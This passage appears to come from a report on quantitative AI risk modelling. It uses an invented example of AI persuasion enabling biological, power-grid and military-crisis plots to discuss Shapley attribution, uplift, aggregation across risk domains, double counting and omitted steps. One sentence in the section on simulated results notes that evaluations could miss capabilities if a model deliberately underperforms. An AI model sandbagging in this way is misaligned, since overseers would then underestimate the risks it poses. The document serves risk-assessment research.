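Another way to get shares that add up to 100% is to remove the factors one after another and credit each with the further fall in risk. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines this kind of calculation in causal terms, by comparing people's actual health with what it would have been if chosen risk factors had been set to other values. The difficulty is that the shares depend on the order of removal. In the invented example, S gets 100% if it is removed first but nothing if it is removed last, because no risk is left by then.

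The Shapley value averages over all possible orders. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. It is usually described in terms of adding factors rather than removing them, which gives the same average. For *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is

share of *i* = sum over all sets K without *i* of [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × (risk with K and *i* − risk with K)

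where K is a set of factors already present and *k* is the number of factors in it. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in K come before *i*.

Four factors have 24 orders, and S is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth.

| Plots whose other steps are already present | Risk that S adds |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.0195 |
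| Three | 0.0285 |

The average of the four values is 0.0145, or 51% of the total. The remaining 49% is divided equally among A1, A2 and A3, at about 16% each. For the biological attack alone, the Shapley value splits the 0.01 equally between persuasion and the laboratory work instead of attributing the full amount to both.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the method to attribute risk to individual actions in systems of several interacting AI agents, and lists four axioms that it satisfies:

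- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total risk.
- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- Nullity: a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a risk is the sum of two others, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

No other method of division satisfies all four. Linearity is convenient for totals such as the expected number of disasters, which is 0.03 in the example. The analyst can divide each disaster separately and add the results, which gives persuasion exactly half.

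The figure of 51% doesn't correspond to anything in the world, however. Removing the persuader would cut the risk by 100%, and no experiment that removed or added persuasion could confirm that its share was about half. Greenland and Robins raise this objection in a legal setting. If a person's illness required both asbestos and smoking, all of it is causally attributable to each. How much each responsible party should pay is, in their words, "a legal rather than a scientific problem". At the time, courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full, even when the victim had smoked. This practice violates the symmetry axiom without being wrong about what caused the illness.

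The division also depends on how many steps the modeller splits the plot into. In a single attack where every step is necessary, each step gets an equal share. If the modeller splits the laboratory work into three necessary steps, persuasion's share of the biological attack falls from a half to a quarter, although the attack itself hasn't changed. The share of the risk that disappears when persuasion is removed stays at 100%.

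*On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other and to Game Theoretic Values* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) identifies one special case in which the Shapley value has a causal meaning. If components are equally likely to break down in any order and nobody repairs them, a component's Shapley value is the probability that its breakdown is the one that stops the system. The steps of a terrorist plot don't happen in random order. The group recruits its insider early and releases the pathogen last, so a measure that attributed all the risk to the last step would attribute none to persuasion.

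### Comparing with human persuaders

All the figures so far compare the present with a world that has no capable persuaders. To find the uplift from AI, an analyst instead compares the present with the baseline, which has human persuaders only. Suppose, for illustration, that S would have a probability of 0.15 in the baseline. The total risk would then be 0.15 × 0.1426 = 0.0214. The uplift is the difference between this and the present total, which is 0.0071, or 25% of the present total.

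That percentage is very sensitive to the baseline. If the baseline were the 0.1 used earlier for human persuaders, AI would account for 50%. The percentage is also easy to confuse with the increase over the baseline, which is 33% in the first case and 100% in the second. This matters when a company or regulator sets a threshold for uplift instead of total risk.

AI systems may help with the other steps too. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 would each have a probability of 0.04 without AI instead of 0.05. The baseline risk is then 0.0173, and AI as a whole accounts for 39% of the present total. Removing only its help with persuasion would cut the total by 25%, and removing only its other help would cut it by 19%. These add up to 44%, more than the 39% for both, because the two kinds of help multiply each other's effect.

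The Shapley value can also divide this uplift. *Explaining Risks* (2025), which is about financial models, describes a version in which an absent factor takes a baseline value instead of zero. With this version, persuasion gets 23% and the other help gets 17%, which add up to the 39% uplift except for rounding. This makes more sense for AI risk than dividing the whole total, because it doesn't attribute to AI systems what human persuaders could already do.

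SaferAI and its partners estimated baselines for the cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* from historical attack data, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI, and had cybersecurity experts check the figures. The uplift, or rise above the baseline, was harder to estimate for persuasion than for most other steps. The team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and had to extrapolate from benchmarks of hacking and software vulnerabilities. Those benchmarks are a weak basis for deciding how much of the uplift comes from persuasion, because persuasiveness depends on more than general ability.

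To save the experts' time, the team also did not ask about uplift for any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This omission matters little for a single attack, because the step's success rate can rise by at most 18% of its baseline value. But AI might still make the step much cheaper and allow many more attacks. The team calls this volume uplift and distinguishes it from efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). Persuasion could contribute to all three, so an analyst who measured only success rates would miss part of its contribution to the risk.

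### When bribery can replace persuasion

In the example, persuasion is essential to every plot. Real attackers usually have alternatives. Suppose that the grid attackers could also bribe an employee or steal the password, that one of these works with an illustrative probability of 0.3, and that this is independent of S. The attack now needs either route together with the other steps (A2):

(1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × 0.05 = 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.022

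Without persuasion, the probability is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so removing persuasion cuts the risk of this attack by 32% instead of 100%. Removing it now cuts the risk across all three disasters by 63%.

Alternatives can also make the shares add up to less than 100%. Closing both routes would prevent the grid attack completely, but preventing only bribery and theft would cut its risk by 55%, and preventing only persuasion would cut it by 32%, which makes 86% in total. The missing 14% comes from attacks where both routes were open, so closing just one would not have stopped them.

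The effect of removing persuasion also depends on how the attackers choose between routes. Murray and colleagues use an OR gate when attackers can try every route, giving social engineering and software flaws as an example, and what they call a CHOICE gate when taking one route rules out the others. If the grid attackers had to commit to one route before knowing whether a good persuader would be available, they would do better to choose bribery or theft, which has a 0.3 chance of working. Removing persuasion would then have no effect on this attack.

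Persuasion's share can therefore change without any change in AI. If stricter controls on money and passwords reduced the probability for bribery and theft from 0.3 to 0.1, the grid attack would become less likely, but removing persuasion would then cut its risk by 64% instead of 32%. Greenland and Robins describe the same effect with phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains too much of one amino acid. In a population where everyone ate little of it, the fraction of disability attributable to the gene would be close to zero. An attributable fraction describes one population under one set of conditions, so a published figure for persuasion may not hold under others.

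### Which measure suits which decision

A developer deciding whether to withhold a persuasive model needs to know the uplift, calculated with the attackers' alternatives included. In the invented example, that is 25% of the total risk if persuasion is essential to every plot, and 16% if bribery or theft can replace it in the grid attack. Both figures assume that no other company offers an equally persuasive model. If two developers each have one, and either would be enough for the plotters, withholding one model achieves nothing, but withholding both removes the whole uplift. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk. The reactor committee's warning about groups applies here, so a regulator has reason to calculate the effect of withholding both models together as well as each one alone.

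A power company can train its employees to check unusual requests, but this doesn't affect the persuader in the other two plots. If the training worked perfectly and the attackers had no other route, it would remove 32% of the total risk, the same as removing A2. Withholding AI persuasion would remove less, 25%, because the training also stops human persuaders. If bribery or theft were available, the two measures would each remove about 16%. So although removing S removes the entire risk, training one company's employees could reduce it as much as withholding AI persuasion from everyone.

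Risk achievement worth becomes more useful once a safeguard is in place, because the developer then needs to know how much the risk would rise if the safeguard failed. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip made a similar distinction between a system's defender, who wants to know the effect of making a component fail-proof, and a saboteur, who wants to know the effect of breaking it. A developer whose filters stop a model from helping with manipulation could calculate how much S would rise without them, and test the filters more often if the increase was large.

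Using the excess fraction to assign responsibility after a disaster can be unfair to the victims. Greenland and Robins discuss proposed US legislation from 1983 that would have paid radiation victims in full only if the probability that radiation had caused their cancer was above 50%. That probability is the etiologic fraction, which may be much higher than the excess fraction that researchers can measure. Under the same rule, an AI developer whose model had written the decisive messages in every attack would owe full damages. But if the court used an uplift of 25% instead of the etiologic fraction, the developer would owe nothing. A court could also divide the damages by the Shapley value or make one party pay for everything. To choose between these rules, it would have to consider what each party knew and could have prevented, which a fault tree does not show.

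## Adding up risk across domains

Calculating persuasion's share of the total risk requires knowing the total. In the invented example, one analyst knows all three plots and can calculate it. In practice, biologists are likely to assess biological attacks while security researchers assess cyberattacks, and someone then has to combine the results from these risk domains. The combined figure can be too high if the same catastrophe is counted in two domains. Separate limits for each domain can also miss an increase in total risk that is spread across all the domains, because the increase in each one is small.

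### What can be added

Expected losses can be added even when the disasters depend on one another. Suppose the biological attack would kill 500,000 people, the attack on the power grid 20,000 and the military crisis 100,000. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the expected deaths are 5,000, 200 and 1,000, for a total of 6,200.

The shared persuader does not change this total. Suppose each disaster, including the biological attack, happens in 100 of 10,000 possible versions of the coming period. If the persuader is shared, more of the disasters fall in the same versions, but the number of deaths across all versions stays the same, and so does the average. Sharing the persuader does change the chance of at least one disaster and the chance of several together.

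Adding expected losses is correct only if the analyst counts each harm once and accounts for how one disaster affects the damage from another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the total loss as a sum, provided that nothing is counted twice. They warn that interactions change the individual losses, so separate assessments can miss shared causes and overlapping consequences.

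For example, a blackout during an epidemic might kill an extra 100,000 people because hospitals could not cope. With a shared persuader, the two attacks coincide with a probability of 0.0005, which adds 50 expected deaths. Independent attacks would add 10. Both figures are small beside 6,200. But if the combination caused a general collapse that killed 100 million people, it would add 50,000 expected deaths with a shared persuader and 10,000 without one. The interaction would then matter far more than the separate disasters, and the dependence between the attacks would matter too.

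The losses also need a common unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm for each attack pathway with and without AI, and add up the differences:

AI-enabled harm = sum over pathways of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Risks can be added up within the cyber domain, where harm is measured in dollars. For biological risk, too little evidence was found to support a figure. For AI systems that automate AI research, the proposed limit is on the pace of progress rather than on harm. These three results therefore can't be added together.

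Converting deaths into dollars would solve part of the problem, but the total would then depend on the exchange rate. Wisakanto and colleagues' severity scale puts 700 deaths on the same level as $7 billion in damage, or $10 million per death. One level up, it puts 40,000 deaths alongside $40 billion, or $1 million per death. The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion. An analyst who used it would make biological attacks look a tenth as serious relative to cyberattacks.

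### One catastrophe in two rows

Many organisations keep a risk register, a table with one row for each danger. Suppose a register has rows for biology, cyber and military crisis, and someone adds a row for manipulation. They reason that persuasion could lead to any of the three disasters, so they enter 0.0285, the probability that at least one of them happens.

| Part of the register | Probability of at least one disaster |
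|---|---|
| Biology, cyber and military crisis, combined correctly | 0.0285 |
| Manipulation | 0.0285 |
| Apparent total | 0.057 |

The apparent total is twice the true one because the two entries, though each correct by itself, describe the same event. Persuasion leads to a disaster in exactly the cases where one of the three disasters happens. Expected deaths would also double, from 6,200 to 12,400.

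Deleting the manipulation row would correct the total, but the register would then omit the harm that manipulation does by itself, such as a destabilised election. It would also no longer show that all three disasters depend on the same capability. A better register has a row for each outcome and a column for each capability. Each entry is the part of the outcome's risk that would disappear without that capability.

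| Outcome | Expected number | Persuasion | Laboratory skill | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Military crisis | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An analyst can add the figures down each column, because each outcome has only one row. The total is 0.03 rather than 0.0285 because the table shows the expected number of disasters. But the capability columns can't be added to each other. Together they come to 0.05, more than the whole risk, for the same reason that attributable shares can exceed 100%. A ministry therefore could not use this table to divide its budget between persuasion, biology and hacking in proportion to their risk.

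The rows also need clear boundaries, such as a rule that war deaths don't count in the row for a destabilised election. Existing lists of AI risks were not designed to be added up. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 categories of risk, acknowledges that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into any one category and urges care in comparing them. Adding the experts' probabilities across the 24 categories would therefore not give the probability of a catastrophe.

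### An increase that no domain notices

If AI raises the probability of a capable persuader (S) from the baseline of 0.15 to 0.2, the probability of at least one disaster increases by 0.0071. The risk in each domain rises from 0.0075 to 0.01, an increase of only 0.0025.

A regulator has decided that no AI system may raise the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.005, and applies this limit to each domain separately. The biology, cyber and military teams each report an increase of half that limit. The system passes all three assessments, although the total increase is well over the limit.

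With ten such domains instead of three, the total increase would be about 0.02, four times the limit, though every team would still report 0.0025. Splitting cyber risk into attacks on power, water and banks and giving each the same limit could therefore, alone, make a framework more permissive.

The regulator could divide the limit between the domains, so that the risk in each may rise by only about 0.0017. The improved persuader would then exceed the limit in all three, and at least one team would notice any rise of more than 0.005 in the expected number of disasters. But the divided limits would be too strict for a system that mainly affects one domain. A model that helped only with laboratory work and raised the biological risk by 0.002 would fail, even though the total increase was less than half of what the regulator would accept. Applying the limit to the total avoids both mistakes,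 but someone must then combine the three assessments.

Murray and colleagues suggest translating a general risk threshold into a limit for each representative risk model. Developers would then work out what safeguards each risk model requires. This order is sensible, but dividing the threshold correctly requires knowing which scenarios become more dangerous together.

The same problem can occur within a single domain. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. As Anterola and colleagues note, it counts property damage from a single incident rather than a year's total. If a persuasive model made possible a hundred unconnected frauds of $100 million each, the losses would total $10 billion, but no single fraud would reach the threshold.

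### Reporting the highest risk instead

Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among scenarios instead of adding risks together. In their framework, assessors rate each scenario on six levels of severity and nine levels of likelihood, and a table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card then shows the highest level overall and the highest in each group of "aspects", which include an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge and the parts of society it could affect. They chose the maximum because an average would let less dangerous scenarios dilute the worst ones.

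Taking the maximum prevents double counting from inflating the overall result. If an assessor enters the biological attack under both persuasion and biology, the highest level stays the same. But the maximum also doesn't reflect how separate risks add up. With the illustrative death tolls, the biological attack and the military crisis would each get level 7 and the grid attack level 6, so the overall result would be 7. It would also be 7 if the biological attack were the only danger, or if there were thirty attacks like it. Because each likelihood level covers a tenfold range, S could rise from 0.2 to 0.3, making every disaster 50% more likely, without changing any of these levels.

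The framework's other main summary is a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so duplicates do matter here. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, because risks are interconnected and an assessor who looks at a system from several angles is less likely to miss something. They place AI-written phishing under knowledge of psychology, for example, but an assessor could also reach a phishing attack on a power grid by considering knowledge of critical systems or effects on infrastructure. Their paper gives no rule against entering one scenario several times, so anyone who treats the grid as a count of separate dangers would first have to merge the duplicates.

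The report card also includes "focused aggregation", in which assessors link each scenario to one or more kinds of damage to society. The six standard categories are the erosion of social ties, economic collapse, infrastructure failure, the breakdown of government, environmental breakdown and the collapse of public health. These categories overlap, like the capability columns in the register, so they can't be added together. A long blackout, for example, could come under infrastructure, the economy and public health. Organisations can also define their own categories. One that wanted to track persuasion could make it a category and see every scenario that depends on it, without adding to the total recorded risk. The links rely heavily on the assessor's judgement, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, so two assessors might describe the same system quite differently.

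### Adding simulated results

Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, which makes repeated random draws to produce a range of totals. The spread of these totals shows how unsure the experts are about the quantities, not how much the results would vary by chance from year to year. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so that one person's pessimism about the number of attackers isn't combined with another's optimism about their chances of success.

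Combining domains requires the same care. Suppose half the experts put S at 0.1 and half put it at 0.3. The average is still 0.2 and the expected number of disasters is still 0.03, but the spread depends on whether the three domain models use the same value of S in each draw.

| Expected number of disasters | Share of draws, same S in all domains | Share of draws, S drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
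| 0.015 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.025 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.035 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.045 | 50% | 12.5% |

If the regulator's limit were 0.04, the first calculation would give a one-in-two chance that the risk is too high, and the second would give a one-in-eight chance. The second is lower because it draws S separately for each domain, which lets a high value in one domain cancel out a low value in another. But S has the same value in every domain, so if the experts are wrong about it, they are wrong everywhere. Teams that work separately can avoid this problem by reporting their risk for several fixed values of S instead of a single range.

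Testing errors can be shared in the same way. If researchers miss some of what an AI model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh any other quantity in their risk models if they included it.

Murray and colleagues would like to produce a "total risk" figure to compare with the level of risk society accepts, but have not yet done so. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack allow 560 combinations, and each model takes so much work that they can cover only a few. One could scale up each model to represent a whole family of attacks, but the families might overlap. If one scenario stood for all phishing by criminal gangs and another for all attacks on hospitals, the total would include the gangs' phishing attacks on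 hospitals twice. Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate the total when rare attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately. The main model would then have to exclude them to avoid counting them twice.

### Several models of the same risk

Adding models of different risks is easy to confuse with combining several models of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons the field should expect to need several models. A model that is good for judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be bad for judging which safeguard would reduce it most. Models with different assumptions can also be checked against each other. Weather forecasters make their forecasts more reliable by averaging several models, giving more weight to those with a better record.

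If two models put the risk of the grid attack at 0.008 and 0.012, the combined estimate is a weighted average of around 0.01, not the sum of 0.02. AI risk modellers have no record of past catastrophes to calculate the weights from, so their averages have a weaker basis than a weather forecast. Agreement between models can still be useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, which could be enough to decide what to fund. But if both models rely on the same guess about S, their agreement is no evidence that the guess is right.

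### Whether a single total is worth having

Wisakanto and colleagues object that reducing an assessment to one number for the whole system loses critical information about how risks differ and interact. In the invented example, the biological attack accounts for 5,000 of the 6,200 expected deaths, and preventing the grid attack would lower the total by only 3%. If the biological risk halved while the military risk rose to three and a half times its present level, the total would not change, but a government would need to prepare quite differently.

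This is a good reason to publish the separate risks alongside the total, but not to omit the total. A developer usually makes one decision about whether to release a model, and that decision affects every domain, so the developer is weighing the combined risk even without calculating it. As the regulator's limit showed, increases that are acceptable in each domain can add up to an unacceptable total.

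A stronger objection is that nobody can yet calculate a complete total. Jackson and colleagues observe that many current methods omit so many scenarios that their results are in effect lower bounds, which makes them poorly suited to setting thresholds. Double counting makes this worse, because a total that omits some catastrophes and counts others twice could be too low or too high. If the analyst removes the duplicates and the estimates for the remaining scenarios are sound, the total is a lower bound. A regulator could then use it to show that a system exceeds the limit, but not that a system is safe.

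## Steps that no domain assesses

A risk total can be incomplete because it leaves out whole scenarios or because it omits a step in a scenario it includes. Dividing the work by domain makes the second kind of omission more likely. In the invented example, biologists would assess the laboratory work, security researchers would assess the intrusion into the power grid, and a manipulation team would probably run experiments on opinions, petitions and small donations, like those of Hackenburg's groups. Even if each team did its job well, nobody would have estimated whether the plotters could persuade a laboratory technician, a supplier with doubts about an order, or an official who has to decide whether a warning is real.

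*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has a gap of this kind. It compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that has to reach a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. The rungs include money, expertise, personnel, access and authority. AI can add rungs by supplying information, code, translations and plans, or by working faster. The guide doesn't list persuasion among these ways of adding rungs, although it is a common way to get personnel and access. The guide then discusses cyber, biological, nuclear and military risks one at a time, and persuasion comes up only as propaganda. For nuclear and military systems, it places lawful authority outside an AI model's reach, but a model that can't hold such authority might still persuade someone who does.

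### Missing, left at the baseline or badly measured

A model can omit a persuasion step, include it but leave it at its human baseline, or measure it with an unsuitable test. The table shows how each fault changes the results for the biological attack, using the earlier figures of 0.2 for the persuader with AI, 0.15 without it and 0.05 for the other steps. The last row assumes, again for illustration, that the test detects only a fifth of the improvement.

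| Treatment of recruitment | Estimated risk | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Included and measured correctly | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Missing | 0.05 | 0 |
| Left at the human baseline | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 0 |
| Measured with an unsuitable test | 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008 | 0.0005 |

Leaving out recruitment makes the attack look five times as likely as it is, because the model in effect treats recruitment as certain to succeed. A biologist might defend the overestimate as caution, but the model could not show developers that a more persuasive AI system had raised the risk, or show laboratories that looking after their staff would lower it.

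When persuasion is only one of several routes, leaving it out makes the risk estimate too low rather than too high. In the version of the grid attack where the plotters can also use bribery or theft, the risk is 0.022, but a team that considered only bribery and theft would estimate it at 0.015.

A step left at its baseline is harder to spot because the model looks complete. In one of their cyber models, Murray and colleagues set two early steps, researching the targets and preparing the tools and messages, at 100% success, even though they expect AI to help with both. Since those probabilities can't go any higher, better research on the targets raises the estimated risk only if the experts remember to raise the probability of a later step.

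In their general method, Murray and colleagues link each quantity to the benchmark with the most relevant tasks, even if the match is poor. For the cyber models, the options were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in fields such as cryptography and forensics, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. An AI system could improve on all 80 tasks without getting better at winning a stranger's trust.

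### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice omissions, as reviewers would need to do to catch a missing step. It used a tree of reasons why a car fails to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a pruned version with only three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Participants then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and divided them among the causes shown.

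*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers of the college students who took part. Of these, 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw one pruned tree and 26 saw the other.

| Cause | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
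| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "other" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Deleting branches from the diagram does not change how likely a car is to fail, so the probability assigned to "other" should have risen by the total probability of the deleted branches. With the first pruned tree, it should have grown sixfold, but it did not even double. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still shown.

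A second study had the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a failure to start, from any cause, was less likely. The second finding matters more for catastrophe models, where nobody knows the total probability in advance and a forgotten branch could lower the estimate.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Going by the first group's answers, the second group should have put "other" at 44.1, but the average was 21.5. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing probability to "other" and the students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. But the mechanics still left more than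 half of it out of "other".

Later critics mostly accepted the result but disagreed about its cause. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, pointed out that people may put a fault in a different category when its branch is missing. Someone who sees no ignition branch might count ignition faults under the battery, which is not really a mistake about probability. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others: that people don't think of causes they can't see, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the important ones. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is one in seven for the full tree and one in four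 for a pruned one. That difference alone would multiply "other" by 1.75, which is close to the increase seen with the first pruned tree but not the second.

For AI risk, the best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If experts forget steps that aren't shown, a checklist should help. If they put recruitment under another heading, such as "obtains access", some of its probability may still be in the model, but nobody can tell how much. Trust in the person who drew the tree would be the most worrying cause, because a government or company framework carries far more authority than a tree shown in a psychology experiment.

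### Why a separate branch gets more probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994) developed a general explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

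If A covers two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, without naming them, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

People usually judge an event more probable when its possibilities are listed separately, even though the list covers the same events, because naming the possibilities reminds them of evidence they had overlooked. In one study, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the question was split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. With a list of seven natural causes, they added up to 127%.

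The same could happen with a step called "the attackers get into the company's network". Suppose an expert's support for this step is 2 and the support for failure is 8, which gives a probability of 0.2. If the expert is asked separately about software flaws, persuasion and theft, the support might be 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These add up to 3, which raises the probability to 0.27 if the support for failure stays at 8.

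The car experiments fit this account. A branch seemed more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split it in two, while extra detail under the existing branches had only small effects. Adding "including by deception" in small print under "initial access" would therefore probably raise the perceived importance of deception less than giving it a branch of its own.

But unpacking does not necessarily make an estimate more accurate. No more than 100% of deaths can be natural, so the students who considered seven causes clearly estimated too high a share. People could likewise assign too much probability to a separate branch for persuasion, particularly when it brings to mind a vivid story about an irresistible chatbot.

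### When a longer list makes a disaster look unlikely

Splitting a step into alternative routes tends to raise an estimate, while splitting it into required steps tends to lower it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the second effect the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

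Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate each stage without fully imagining that the earlier ones have already happened, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to one, and they ignore other routes to the same outcome. A Trump who had survived five of the stages would have been a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was judging in 2015.

The estimate for recruitment in the biological attack could go wrong in the same way. Recruitment has a probability of 0.2 as a single step. If a modeller divides it into six required steps and cautiously gives each a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.016, about a thirteenth of the original estimate. To get back to 0.2, the six probabilities would need to average about 0.76. The 0.016 is also the probability when the plotters approach only one person. If they approached ten, the chance of recruiting at least one would be about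 0.15 if the attempts were independent, but attempts by the same persuader are not.

The dispute extends to estimates of AI catastrophe as a whole. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to this style of argument in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival needs many things to go right and that a failure at any of several points would be enough for disaster. On that view, an estimate based on a list of the requirements for survival, rather than those for disaster, would make disaster look likely.

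Decomposition has a good defence, however. The three habits Yudkowsky describes are all mistakes in carrying out the method, and a careful modeller can correct them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Overall judgements can also be biased. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than to the break in relations alone. The first cannot be more probable, because it includes the second. A detailed story about a persuader, an insider and a pathogen could seem too plausible in the same way, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a useful check. *The Use of the Decomposition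 Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) also provides some direct evidence for decomposition, since it found that people estimated unfamiliar quantities more accurately when they broke them into parts.

Murray and colleagues try to balance the benefits and drawbacks of splitting a model into smaller steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show where a defence would do most good. But a list of specific routes will always leave out some that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for each small step, so that their combined estimate describes no coherent attack. The modellers therefore stop splitting when the choice of parts would introduce more error than a single estimate.

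For persuasion, it would be sensible to estimate the step both as a whole and as a product of smaller steps. If experts put recruitment at 0.2 as a whole but their estimates for its six smaller steps multiply to 0.016, at least one of the answers is badly wrong, and they have a specific discrepancy to discuss.

### Persuasion in published risk models

Persuasion, in the form of deception, is the main method of attack in two of the nine cyber models from Murray and colleagues. One is about fraudulent invoices and the other is about phishing messages that install data-stealing software. The remaining seven rely on bought passwords, floods of internet traffic, flaws in public-facing software, malware, or a route from an office network into industrial controls. Recruiting an insider is not the named method in any of them.

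In the two models of infrastructure attacks, which most resemble the grid attack in the invented example, getting into the network remains one general step because these attackers' methods are often unknown or vary a lot. Persuasion may therefore be part of that step, but support theory suggests that experts would give it too little weight there.

Of the nine models, the invoice fraud model had the largest uplift from the AI systems of the time. The rationales generated by the language models standing in for experts included AI's help with personalised emails and with research on the victims. This suggests that estimators take persuasion into account when the scenario is explicitly about it. It is weak evidence about the true size of the effect, since the experts were simulated and the benchmarks measured hacking rather than persuasion.

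Two models in the same domain can also leave out a step between them. The phishing model ends when the criminals put the stolen passwords up for sale, but most of the harm comes later, when somebody else uses them. Murray and colleagues estimated that harm only roughly, and only for ransomware. They suggest connecting the models in a chain, which would also help to model cases where a persuader supplies an insider to a separate group of plotters.

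Biological models more often leave out recruitment because of the attacker they choose. Murray and colleagues describe Halstead and Righetti as estimating how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make a pathogen. A lone terrorist has no accomplices to recruit, but might still have to deceive a supplier. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) tested people on five stages from the first idea to release, none of which was recruitment. The trials in the CSIS guide measured written protocols and laboratory work. The guide mentions a capable insider only as someone AI could help, not as someone the plotters would first have to win over.

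Three examples are too few to show how common the omission is. But recruitment has mattered in real plots. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited its scientists by converting them to its beliefs.

Cyber modellers have a shared list, MITRE ATT&CK, which divides attacks into 14 tactics. Murray and colleagues considered each one before deciding whether a model needed it. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for harmful manipulation or biological weapons. Partial substitutes include an existing model of the phases of a social engineering attack, which *Digital Deception* (2023) uses to analyse AI-assisted fraud, and DISARM, an open catalogue of the techniques of disinformation campaigns. Neither is a common standard for the teams that model biological, cyber and military risks.

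### Why partial coverage may not give a lower bound

Jackson and colleagues describe current estimates as lower bounds. This is correct when the estimates omit scenarios, but not always when they omit steps. In the invented example, the expected number of disasters across all three domains is 0.03. Biologists who leave out recruitment would report 0.05 for the biological attack alone, so the estimate would be too high even if nobody modelled the other two disasters.

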